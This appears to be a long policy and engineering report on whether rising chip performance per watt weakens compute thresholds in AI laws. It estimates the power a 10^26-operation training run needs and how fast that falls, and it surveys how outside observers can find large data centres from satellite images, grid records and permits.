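# Performance per watt and compute thresholds: whether efficiency gains weaken a lever of AI governance

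## What compute thresholds are and why efficiency is said to defeat them

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, or a computing speed, above which a law imposes a duty or a ban. The European Union, California and New York have all written one into their AI legislation to single out the models that took the most computation to build, which tend to be the most capable and so could do the most harm. Although a threshold is a single number, it is harder to check from outside who has crossed it. Many plans for doing so rely on the fact that a large training run needs a large building and a great deal of electricity. But each generation of chips does more work per watt than the last, so a run that once needed a site conspicuous on satellite images might, in time, fit into one that attracts no attention.

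### Operations, speed and power

Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one step of basic arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored as digits plus an exponent (12.345 becomes 12345 × 10^-3). The speed of a chip, or of a cluster of connected chips, is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, liken the amount of computation to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP/s then corresponds to the car's speed.

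*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip once standard for AI work, which runs at up to 312 trillion FLOP/s and so performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's and New York's laws, would keep about 41,000 of these chips busy for three months at full speed. Real runs reach only part of that speed, a share engineers call utilisation, so they need more chips or more time.

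Training a language model means showing it a very large body of data and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that make up the model. The long first stage, pretraining, gives the model its general abilities. Developers then fine-tune it on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a score for each attempt guides the adjustment. Training compute is the total number of operations used in training, although people disagree about whether to count the stages after pretraining. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers.

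A chip's power draw, in watts, is the energy it uses per second. Facility power is the total draw of a data centre, including the chips, cooling and electrical losses, and is usually measured in megawatts (millions of watts). Performance per watt is a chip's speed divided by its power draw. Since a watt is one joule per second, this equals the number of operations the chip performs per joule, so a chip with twice the performance per watt can do the same work on half the electricity.

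### What a threshold can be for

Most thresholds in law act as filters that determine which models a developer must report, test or publish a safety plan for. A threshold can also ban training any model above it. None of the laws described below does this, though several treaty proposals would. Thresholds can also apply to machines, so that anyone who owns a cluster above a certain speed has to register it. Heim and Koessler treat cluster limits as a different type of threshold because they apply to possessing hardware, whether the owner uses it for training or for serving customers.

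How much an occasional missed training run matters depends on what the threshold is used for. A regulator using it as a filter can miss one run in twenty and still have a good picture of the industry, but a ban with the same miss rate may fail altogether if the missed run is the one it was meant to prevent. A register of clusters can help inspectors identify where a hidden run could take place.

### The rules in December 2026

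The EU AI Act sets the lowest threshold for its heavier duties. The current text of *Article 51*, published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed the threshold or will do so. It must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A provider can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can itself classify a model below it as posing one. Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technological change makes this necessary, and gives "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as examples. The Commission uses a much lower figure, 10^23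 FLOP, as a rough sign that a model counts as general-purpose at all, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, sets its compute threshold at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes as well as the original training run. It also covers developers that have only begun training but intend to exceed the threshold. The heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models. With each new model, a developer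 must publish details such as the release date and intended uses, but need not disclose the number of operations. By January 2027 and every year after, a state department must recommend whether to update these definitions, considering among other things whether anyone other than the developer could verify which developers they cover.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition almost word for word. On 27 March 2026, Governor Hochul signed the amendments that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the text from the New York State Senate, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Although the office that receives the statement may ask for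 more, the act lists only the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, so the requirement is less like a licence than it sounds.

Illinois followed in July 2026. Its law requires an independent third party to audit each developer's compliance every year from 2028, a requirement that Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) single out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as substantially harmonised.

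President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set a federal threshold in the United States. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and companies to report the existence and location of any cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 FLOP/s. A cluster running at exactly that speed would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days and the EU's 10^25 in 28 hours. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The state laws may not last either. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a draft that would override them and give the federal government power to stop the release of dangerous models.

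### The case for counting operations

Lawmakers worry about what a model can do, but Heim and Koessler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, defend thresholds based on training compute largely on practical grounds. Training compute is a single number that a developer can work out cheaply from the model's design or from hardware records. The developer can estimate it before training starts, when the model's abilities cannot yet be tested, and cloud companies can confirm it without seeing the model's design. It also rises with the cost of training. Assuming a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $70 million and of 10^25 at about $7 million, so a high threshold would not affect universities and small firms.

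Heim and Koessler also argue that the measure is hard to cheat. Empirical regularities known as scaling laws link more training compute to lower loss, which is a model's error in predicting data, and lower loss tends to go with greater capability. A developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold therefore ends up with a weaker model. But the links from compute to loss, from loss to capability and from capability to risk are all loose, and Heim and Koessler accept that compute is only a very crude proxy for risk. They therefore insist that a threshold should decide who gets a closer look, and that tests of the model should decide what happens next. They compare it to an American environmental assessment, which checks whether a contaminant exceeds some concentration before anyone pays for a full study.

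The claim about cheating holds for a fixed training method, but methods improve. Heim and Koessler reply that this is natural progress, not circumvention. That is a fair description of motives, but a threshold still misses a capable model trained with less compute than it specifies, whether the developer was trying to avoid the law or just to train efficiently.

### Runs that nobody declares

Current laws rely on self-declaration. In the EU the provider notifies the Commission, and in California the developer determines for itself whether the statute applies. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways this can go wrong. A provider may underreport a training run's compute, or it may not report the run at all.

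Erben and colleagues suggest detecting underreported compute by asking providers for two estimates, one from the hardware (how many chips ran, for how long, at what utilisation) and one from the model's size and the amount of training data. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so only a gap of more than a factor of ten would count as evidence of a false report. A regulator could add a third estimate from energy consumption, which the AI Act already requires providers to document. Efficient chips don't weaken this check as long as the regulator knows which chips were used. But the provider also supplies the energy figure, and Erben and colleagues concede that comparing a provider's own numbers cannot expose a careful fraud.

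Regulators would need other ways to find unreported training runs. The law could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers and protect employees who report violations. Regulators could question developers whose models perform far better than their declared compute would predict. They could also map large clusters using company announcements, chip sales, satellite images and energy tracking. Erben and colleagues would reserve this mapping mostly for high-risk actors suspected of persistent false reporting, and note that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, where European law is harder to enforce.

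Most of what these laws do today therefore does not depend on observing power use and buildings from outside, because a company that sells a model to the public has staff, suppliers and customers who know about it. Such observation becomes important when a developer conceals a training run, or when one state does not trust another's assurance that it has no concealed runs.

### The argument under test

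In those cases rising efficiency looks like a serious threat. The reasoning goes:

1. A compute threshold works only if the authority behind it can find out who has crossed it.
2. The authority finds out about undeclared runs from their power draw and their buildings.
3. Rising performance per watt shrinks the power draw and the buildings that a run of a given size needs.
4. So, as performance per watt rises, compute thresholds lose their force.

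This is the detection argument. Its premise about shrinking power is close to plain arithmetic, but its conclusion holds only if the run shrinks below the detection limit, the smallest site or load that a given method reliably finds. If observers can find a 10-megawatt site, a run that falls from 100 megawatts to 50 is no better hidden than before. The premise also concerns a run of fixed size. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so the largest runs can draw more power every year even while the smallest run above a legal line draws less. Besides power and buildings, observers can use the other clues listed above. The requirement that the authority be able to know who has crossed the line is strict for a ban but rather loose for a filter.

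People who doubt thresholds often make a different point, that researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay by Dean Ball from the spring of 2024, compares thresholds with American banking law, which treats banks differently according to their capital. Banks still want to grow, whereas AI companies would want to cut the cost of computation even if no law existed, and a threshold gives them one more reason. Ball's example is a model from the company Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about an eighteenth as many parameters, though a saving in parameters is not the same as a saving in training operations. If regulators raise the threshold to follow the largest runs, the law covers only a few big companies, while smaller ones soon match the previous year's capabilities and stay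 below the threshold. If regulators leave it at 10^26 operations, cheaper computing eventually brings much of the industry under a rule written for its leaders.

This argument from algorithms concerns capable models that never cross the threshold, so it holds even if regulators can detect every run that does. In Hyperdimensional, better hardware has the opposite effect, because cheaper computation pushes more developers over the threshold, and the objection there is that the law catches too many of them. A trustworthy meter in every data centre would reveal unseen runs above the threshold but would do nothing about capable models below it. Lowering the threshold is the obvious remedy for those models, but it would make detection harder because smaller runs draw less power.

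How much algorithmic progress weakens a compute threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. Erben and colleagues recommend using it to identify the ten to twenty most advanced models, and would raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 so that regulators can keep up. For that purpose, it matters less that a given capability takes less compute to reach, provided that leading developers keep putting the compute they save into larger training runs, as they have tended to do. Algorithmic progress is a bigger problem for a ban meant to prevent anyone from obtaining a particular capability, because the ban's threshold would have to fall as fast as algorithms improve.

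## Performance per watt and the power a training run needs

Whether efficiency gains can make an undeclared training run undetectable depends on how much electricity a run of a given size draws and how fast that amount falls as chips improve. The performance-per-watt figures that chip makers publish don't directly give either quantity, because they describe a single chip at top speed, while an outside observer can at best estimate the electricity use of a whole data centre.

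### From the chip to the facility

Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is a useful reference point because analysts often measure the size of a data centre in H100-equivalents. Its peak speed with 16-bit numbers is 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps databases of AI models, chips and data centres. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives its peak efficiency as 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt, which implies a power rating of about 700 watts.

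Training runs don't reach their chips' peak speed, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. A 2023 Epoch AI survey of AI hardware put utilisation in training at 20 to 70%. Meta reported 38 to 43% for the largest of its Llama 3.1 models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a study of about 500 systems, assumes 40%. At that rate an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and it keeps drawing power while it waits. The 2023 survey also found that peak speed doubled every 2.3 years, but memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, doubled only about every four. Unless engineers keep finding ways round that gap, achieved efficiency will rise more slowly than peak efficiency.

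Facility power covers cooling, losses, and the ordinary processors and networking equipment that work alongside the AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the AI chips use about 40% of the total, so Epoch AI multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5 when it estimates worldwide AI power. For an H100, that gives 1.75 kW of facility power.

Figures for individual sites usually refer to IT power, the capacity available to the computing hardware, excluding cooling and losses. To convert it to facility power, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) multiplies by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and by 1.4 for everyone else, unless there is better evidence for a site. We can check the 1.75 kW against Colossus 1, a data centre in Tennessee that Elon Musk's AI company built. Epoch AI estimates that in September 2024 it had computing power equal to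 about 100,000 H100s and 139 MW of IT power. That is 1.4 kW of IT power per chip, or 1.7 to 1.9 kW with cooling and losses.

These figures are capacities, and sites rarely run at full capacity. Epoch AI puts typical average draw at 60 to 80% of capacity, so an H100 with 1.75 kW of capacity behind it would draw 1.05 to 1.4 kW on average. The "power of an H100" can therefore mean anything from 0.7 to 1.9 kW. The choice of figure alone can throw off an estimate of how visible a run would be by more than a factor of two, before any assumption about progress.

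### What counts as one operation

Chips store numbers in a fixed number of bits. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant decimal digits, a 16-bit number holds three or four, and a 4-bit number can take only sixteen values. Arithmetic on shorter numbers needs smaller circuits and moves less data, so a chip can do more of it per second and per joule, but with coarser rounding. Neural networks tolerate a good deal of rounding, so chip makers have put much effort into short formats.

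Epoch AI lists the H100 at 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, about a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed. With 8-bit numbers it reaches 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s, twice its 16-bit speed, according to Epoch AI's 2023 survey. Shorter numbers account for only part of the gain over 32-bit arithmetic, because Nvidia also built special circuits for multiplying matrices in the shorter formats. Chips in the survey averaged about 8 times their own 32-bit speed with 16-bit arithmetic, 13 times with 8-bit and 18 times with 4-bit.

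Compute thresholds in law don't account for any of this. California's 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" can be 32-bit or 4-bit operations. If a developer trains the same model on the same data with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, the number of operations stays the same, but on H100s the run needs about half the electricity. The saving is real if the 8-bit model is as good. But developers often train in higher precision because rounding harms accuracy, according to the 2023 survey. A developer who loses accuracy this way may need more operations to make up for it, which would cancel some of the apparent gain in FLOP per watt.

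Low precision therefore lets a run at the 10^26-operation threshold draw less power, which makes the run harder to detect. It can also make each operation contribute less to training, so that the model is weaker than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. A regulator who sees only the operation count cannot tell how much the second effect offsets the first.

Between 2019 and 2025, AI training moved from 32-bit to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit arithmetic. The database Pilz and colleagues use for the size of past training runs counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. Some of the growth in training compute over those years therefore consists of lower-precision operations, which each use less energy.

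One alternative is to multiply the number of operations by the number of bits in each. Epoch AI compares chips by this measure, called Total Processing Performance, and the United States uses it in its export controls. The H100 scores the same at 16 bits as at 8, since it does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. The correction is imperfect for newer chips. Nvidia's B300, released in 2025, runs at 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and, according to Epoch AI's comparison of Nvidia with Huawei, at 13.5 × 10^15 with 4-bit numbers. That is 5.4 times as fast, while the number of bits alone would suggest four times. A developer who could train well in 4-bit arithmetic would still gain about a third under a bit-weighted threshold, compared with a factor of five under a plain count of operations.

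### How fast efficiency has risen

The most quoted figure is Epoch AI's estimate that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips rises by 40% a year, or doubles every two years. It covers the best chips at peak performance. In the 2023 survey, which held the number format fixed at 32 bits, Epoch AI found a doubling every three years, or about 26% a year. The two estimates cover different chips and periods, so the gap between them doesn't cleanly measure how much shorter formats contributed. But it is consistent with shorter formats, and the circuits built for them, accounting for a good part of the faster rate.

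Pilz and colleagues measured efficiency for whole supercomputers, which is more relevant to detection. They took the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they entered service between 2019 and early 2025, and divided each one's peak 16-bit speed by the power its data centre needed, including cooling. Efficiency grew by a factor of 1.34 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.25 to 1.43. Nearly all the gain came from newer chips. Improvements in cooling and power conversion contributed less than 5% a year and have little room to continue, since the best facilities already lose only a small share of their power to cooling and conversion. Where owners had not published a power figure, Pilz and colleagues estimated one from the number and type of chips, so the trend partly reflects chip specifications.

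Power requirements doubled each year over the same period, growing faster than efficiency. Owners bought 1.6 times as many chips each year, and each chip was 1.6 times as fast, so total speed grew about 2.5 times a year, which more than offset the energy saved per operation.

More recent data on single sites imply a similar rate of improvement. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for IT power every ten months. Over a year, capacity grows by a factor of 3.3 and power by a factor of 2.3, which implies that efficiency improves by a factor of about 1.4. Pilz and colleagues also relied on Epoch AI's hardware data, which weakens the agreement as evidence. The record also passes between companies that use different chips. Google's site at Papillion, which held the power record in August 2024, had about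 3 kW of IT power for each H100-equivalent, twice as much as Colossus 1, so part of the later improvement came from starting at an inefficient site.

Physics will eventually stop the trend. Today's processors use a transistor technology called CMOS, which uses some energy every time a transistor switches. In 2023 Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu added up the least energy that switching, charging the wires and leakage could require. They estimated that CMOS processors could become roughly 200 times more efficient than those of 2023. At 40% a year, that would take about 16 years, which puts the limit near the end of the 2030s, too late to help a regulator who is worried about the next five years.

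### Chips on sale and chips announced

Forecasts for the next few years depend on which chips manufacturers release. Most computing power now comes from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. According to Epoch AI's sales data, these two products accounted for nearly four-fifths of spending on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025. Each Blackwell processor in a GB200 does about 2.5 times as many 16-bit operations a second as an H100. The later Blackwell Ultra has the same 16-bit speed but is faster at 4-bit arithmetic.

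Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, could break the trend. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell. At 40% a year, that gain would take five years, and Rubin follows Blackwell by about two. But a vendor's figure can include gains in 4-bit arithmetic or in serving finished models, which don't fully carry over to training in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI expects Rubin and Blackwell Ultra to make up most of Nvidia's output in 2026, so measurements from Rubin sites should show fairly soon how much of the gain applies to training. Nvidia has only announced the generation after Rubin, Feynman, which it expects to ship in 2028 with stacked layers of circuitry and a new manufacturing process from the Taiwanese company TSMC.

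Google designs its own chips, called TPUs. The sixth-generation Trillium came out in 2024 with a 16-bit speed of 9.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, close to the H100's, and Google had the seventh generation in production by the end of 2025. Until recently Google used TPUs itself or rented them out, but it and Broadcom have now begun selling them to other companies. This will make it harder to infer which chips a site contains from who owns it.

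Progress can be uneven. AMD's MI325X, released in October 2024, had the same 16-bit speed as the MI300X from ten months earlier, 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. By the end of 2025, AMD had two newer models on the market, the MI350X and MI355X. A trend line of 40% a year averages over such pauses and the jumps between them.

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is several years behind. Its current flagship, the Ascend 950, delivers about half the 8-bit performance of an H100. One version, the 950PR, went into mass production early in 2026, and Huawei scheduled the other, the 950DT, for the last quarter of the year. Huawei plans to double performance with each of its next two models, the second of which, the Ascend 970, is due in late 2028. Epoch AI expects transistor density to rise by only about 20% between the 950 and the 970, because American export controls keep the most advanced manufacturing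 machines out of China. Most of the planned fourfold gain must therefore come from larger pieces of silicon and more of them in each package. Bigger chips also draw more power, so Huawei's performance per watt is likely to grow much more slowly than its performance.

### From operations to megawatts

A training run's power follows from four quantities: the number of operations, the operations that the facility can do per joule at peak speed, the utilisation, and the duration. Dividing the first by the second and third gives the energy of the run in joules, and dividing the energy by the duration in seconds gives the average power in watts:

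average facility power = training compute ÷ (peak FLOP per joule of the facility × utilisation × duration)

At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 operations on H100s with 16-bit numbers needs about 70 gigawatt-hours, assuming for now that each chip accounts for 1 kW of facility power. Each chip's peak of 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second gives the facility a peak efficiency of 9.9 × 10^11 operations per joule. At 40% utilisation it achieves about 4 × 10^11, so the run needs 2.5 × 10^14 joules. Spread over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, that is 32 MW. Counting chips gives the same answer, because each one performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so the run needs about 32,500 of them at 1 kW each.

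The table changes one input at a time and leaves the rest as they were.

| Change to the run | H100s needed | Average facility power |
|---|---|---|
| None (10^26 FLOP, 90 days, 40% utilisation, 1 kW per chip) | 32,500 | 32 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,250 | 3 MW |
| 10^24 FLOP | 325 | 0.3 MW |
| One year instead of 90 days | 8,000 | 8 MW |
| 30 days instead of 90 | 97,000 | 97 MW |
| 20% utilisation | 65,000 | 65 MW |
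| 70% utilisation | 18,600 | 19 MW |
| 1.75 kW per chip | 32,500 | 57 MW |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 16,200 | 16 MW |

The 1 kW figure is the weakest input. It is at the bottom of the plausible range for real H100s, which have an estimated average draw of 1.05 to 1.4 kW each and a capacity of 1.75 kW. An H100 site would therefore draw 34 to 45 MW during the run and need equipment for 57 MW. Satellite images show cooling equipment, so capacity is the better figure to compare them with, while average draw is better for electricity records.

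The figure of 1 kW per H100-equivalent fits the Blackwell generation better. Colossus 2, the successor to Colossus 1, had about 946 MW of IT power in the summer of 2026 and computing capacity equal to 1.1 million H100s, or 0.86 kW of IT power per H100-equivalent. Multiplying by 1.2 to 1.4 to cover cooling and losses gives 1.0 to 1.2 kW. So 32 MW slightly underestimates the capacity a 10^26 run would need on the efficient hardware of 2026. Epoch AI says its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, and a factor of 1.4 equals a year of progress in efficiency.

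The table overstates the effect of utilisation on power, because a chip that does useful work only 20% of the time draws less than its full power while it waits. The real difference between a well-run and a badly run training job is therefore smaller than the gap between 19 and 65 MW. But a developer who wants to hide a training run has a strong incentive to run it well, and a good engineering team could plausibly cut the power by a quarter.

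Duration is the factor a developer controls most. Stretching the run to a year leaves the energy at 70 gigawatt-hours but cuts the power and the number of chips to a quarter. The developer can buy 8,000 chips instead of 32,500, which saves more than $600 million at the 2025 price of about $26,000 for an H100. But a commercial developer that takes a year over a run its rivals finish in three months will release an outdated model. Even so, the duration of the largest runs has been growing by about 1.4 times a year, according to the estimate that Pilz and colleagues use. A government or group that wanted a particular dangerous capability, and did not care about being first to market, could accept the delay.

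### When a run at the threshold drops out of sight

If the detection limit is 10 MW, the number of years until a run falls below it is the logarithm of the run's present power divided by 10 MW, over the logarithm of the factor by which efficiency improves each year. At 1.4 times a year, a run that needs 32 MW in December 2026 would fall below the limit after about three and a half years, in mid-2030.

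If efficiency improves more slowly, the run takes longer to fall below 10 MW. It takes four years at the 34% a year that Pilz and colleagues found for whole facilities, and five at the 26% a year of the 32-bit trend. Estimates for the same run on successive chips are closer to the slower rate. An A100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2020, had a rating of 400 watts and so needed about 1 kW of facility capacity under the multiplier of 2.5. A run of 10^26 operations over 90 days would have taken about 103,000 of them and 103 MW. The run takes 57 MW on H100s and, judging by Colossus 2, between 33 and 39 MW on Blackwell chips. The power needed therefore fell by a factor of a little under three in about four and a half years, which implies an efficiency gain of roughly 26% a year. This calculation is rough because the multiplier comes from Blackwell servers and may not fit older ones.

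The 32 MW run would fall below 10 MW sooner if efficiency improved faster, and Nvidia's Rubin chips are the obvious candidate for speeding it up. If Nvidia's 5.4-fold gain applied in full to training, the run would need 6 MW once a developer had enough Rubin chips. Half that gain, 2.7-fold, would leave it at 12 MW.

For a developer who can wait a year, the date may already have passed. The year-long run needs 8 to 10 MW of capacity on Blackwell hardware. On H100s, at 1.75 kW each, it needs 14 MW, just above the limit.

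Lower thresholds are even harder to enforce by looking for power use and buildings. A run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations takes about 3 MW, so a developer could carry it out in a building that nobody would notice. A 90-day run of that size on A100s needed about 10,300 chips and 10 MW, so it was a borderline case even before efficiency gains cut the power by more than half. The Commission's rough line for general-purpose models, 10^23 operations, corresponds to about 32 H100s running for 90 days. Those chips would fit in four of Nvidia's standard eight-chip servers, which would draw about as much power as a small supermarket. Regulators cannot enforce a rule at that level by looking for power use and buildings, whether or not chips improve further.

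### Why Chinese chips leave a larger trace

Efficiency differs between chip makers as well as between years. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a data centre Huawei operates in Inner Mongolia with its own Ascend 910B and 910C chips had the capacity of about 81,000 H100s on 170 MW of IT power in November 2026. That is 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent, nearly two and a half times the figure for Colossus 2. A 10^26 run over 90 days would take 68 MW of IT power there, against 28 MW at Colossus 2. If efficiency improves 1.4 times a year, the gap equals more than two and a half years of progress, so a run on Chinese chips would stay above the detection limit for that much longer.

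These comparisons use peak speeds, and the gap is probably wider in practice. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips are likely to achieve a smaller share of their peak.

The gap may also grow. Another building at Horinger, which Epoch AI expects to open in early 2028 with Ascend 950DT chips, would add 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 MW of IT power. That would be 3.6 kW per H100-equivalent, which is less efficient than the older chips on the same campus. The projection depends on an assumed number of chips and on reported rack occupancy, so it could easily be far off. But it agrees with Huawei's roadmap, in which the company adds silicon faster than it improves it.

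This could somewhat reassure the United States as a treaty partner, because China, the country whose declarations it is most likely to doubt, also makes the chips whose use is easiest to see. But this only applies to runs on Chinese chips. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei had about 130,000 H100-equivalents on 169 MW of IT power in January 2026, or 1.3 kW each, which is close to the figure for an American site full of H100s. An observer who assumed that every Chinese site was as inefficient as Horinger would underestimate Zhangbei's computing capacity by a third or more. To estimate how many operations a site could perform from its visible power, an observer has to know which chips it contains.

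### A fixed threshold against a moving frontier

The power needed for a training run at a fixed compute threshold is falling, but the largest sites keep growing. The record for IT power at a single site rose from 237 MW in August 2024 to 946 MW, at Colossus 2, by June 2026. Epoch AI found that it doubled every ten months over that period. Amazon's New Carlisle site, run for Anthropic, took the record in the autumn with about 1,037 MW, more than the average draw of the city of San Diego. Sites this large can be found without a detection method because companies announce them, local authorities publish their permits, and newspapers report on their power stations.

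Relative to these sites, a threshold of 10^26 operations has quickly become small. The 90-day run needs about 32,500 H100-equivalents, which was two-fifths of the computing capacity of the record site in August 2024 and is now about 3% of Colossus 2's. If Colossus 2 devoted all its chips to one run at 40% utilisation, it would pass 10^26 operations in under three days, while the August 2024 record site would have needed more than five weeks.

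The largest training runs use only part of the largest sites. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025 the biggest industry supercomputers were about ten times as fast as the biggest training runs required, because companies also use them for experiments and for serving customers. If that ratio still held, a frontier run at a 1,000 MW site would use about 100 MW, which is far above any plausible detection limit, and its power use would grow as sites grew.

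The growth of the largest sites could slow. Pilz and colleagues extrapolated their trends to a leading system of 9 GW in 2030, the output of nine nuclear reactors, and doubted that any company could supply so much power in one place. Projects under construction already point to slower growth. The largest site on Epoch AI's list of planned sites is a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin, which would reach 2,263 MW in the spring of 2028. That is 2.4 times the record of June 2026 after 23 months, a doubling every 18 months instead of every ten. The real figure may be higher, because companies will probably announce more sites before then. Even at the slower pace, the power of the largest sites would grow by more than half every year, while the power needed for a run at a fixed threshold would fall by between a fifth and a third.

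Higher performance per watt therefore does little to hide the developers of the ten or twenty most advanced models. But the smallest run covered by a ban at 10^26 operations might take place in an unknown building of 10 or 20 MW, or it might equally use a small part of a known site. More than thirty of the data centres in Epoch AI's database already have the capacity for a 10^26 run in 90 days.

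## Finding large computing sites from outside

An undeclared run in an unfamiliar building is easier to notice than one in a small part of a well-known site. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a building that takes in 30 MW must get rid of about 30 MW of heat, using equipment that stands outdoors. The building also needs a power supply, permits and thousands of chips, and other people hold records of all of these.

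### What observers can see

Cooling equipment is the clearest outside sign of a large computing site. A chiller is a large refrigerator that cools water for the computer halls and blows the heat out through fans, while a cooling tower sheds heat by letting some of the water evaporate. Commercial satellites can resolve objects less than a metre across, so an analyst can count and measure these units in their images. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) classes satellite imaging among the methods a state can use alone, because it needs no one else's permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what countries declare about their nuclear activities. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI treaty could follow the START nuclear agreements, with each side promising not to interfere with the other's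 monitoring.

Wasil and colleagues consider infrared cameras especially promising for concealed sites, because heat is hard to mask. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that a 10 MW AI site has a floor area of roughly 2,000 square metres. That works out at 5 kW of heat per square metre, about five times the strength of midday sun. But satellites measure surface temperature, and fans carry most of the heat away in air or water vapour. Thermal images from Landsat, the main free source, also average the temperature over squares 100 metres wide, five times the area of such a building. Infrared is therefore probably better at showing whether a suspicious building is running than at finding it in a city, where other buildings such as foundries also look warm.

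Electricity suppliers also have evidence of large computing sites. Such a site has to apply for a grid connection, and its meter then shows a high, nearly flat load at all hours, whereas offices and shops use far less at night. Another government would need the utility's cooperation to see those records. Without it, Wasil and colleagues suggest, the government could obtain grid data by spying or install its own devices to measure activity on the grid. It could then estimate the number of operations from the energy used, though Wasil and colleagues expect such rough estimates to catch only large violations.

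Builders need land and permits, and many of those records are public, so reporters can use them to find proposed sites. DCD's *US considering 35 data center-related developments on public land, land records say* lists 17 campuses among the 35 projects. Customs data can reveal a region importing far more AI chips than its declared sites need. Banks can flag unusual payments for hardware, as American banks already do for suspected money laundering. In the early 2010s, one money laundering report from a bank led investigators to an international bribery scheme and more than $100 million in criminal proceeds. Employees can also report what they know, and Wasil and colleagues propose protecting and paying those who do. The American securities regulator gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information.

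### From chillers to chips at one site

Epoch AI's map of large AI data centres is the most detailed public attempt to turn these signs into numerical estimates. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes how its researchers find candidate sites in public sources, locate chillers and cooling towers on satellite and aerial images, and infer from the size of this equipment how much power each site can use. They then compare the result with permits and company statements.

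Counting a site's chillers gives an estimate of its computing power. Manufacturers rate air-cooled chillers at a few hundred tons each, where a ton is 3.5 kW of cooling. A 400-ton chiller therefore removes 1.4 MW of heat, and a building with, for example, 70 of them can run about 98 MW of equipment. Dividing by 1.3 to take out cooling and losses leaves 75 MW for the computing hardware. Epoch AI puts the IT power of the whole Stargate Abilene campus in Texas, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, at 824 MW. That implies about 1,070 MW of facility power, or the heat that roughly 760 such chillers can remove.

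The last step depends on the type of chip. Abilene holds mostly Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. Epoch AI puts the site's total at 1.02 million H100-equivalents, which works out to about 400,000 chips with 2 kW of IT power each.

Each step adds error. Operators install spare chillers, so a count of the equipment gives an upper limit on power, which permits help to correct. A wrong guess about the chips can cause a larger error. At New Carlisle, where Amazon uses chips of its own design, an observer who applied Abilene's ratio of compute to power would estimate nearly 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than 50% above Epoch AI's estimate of 818,000.

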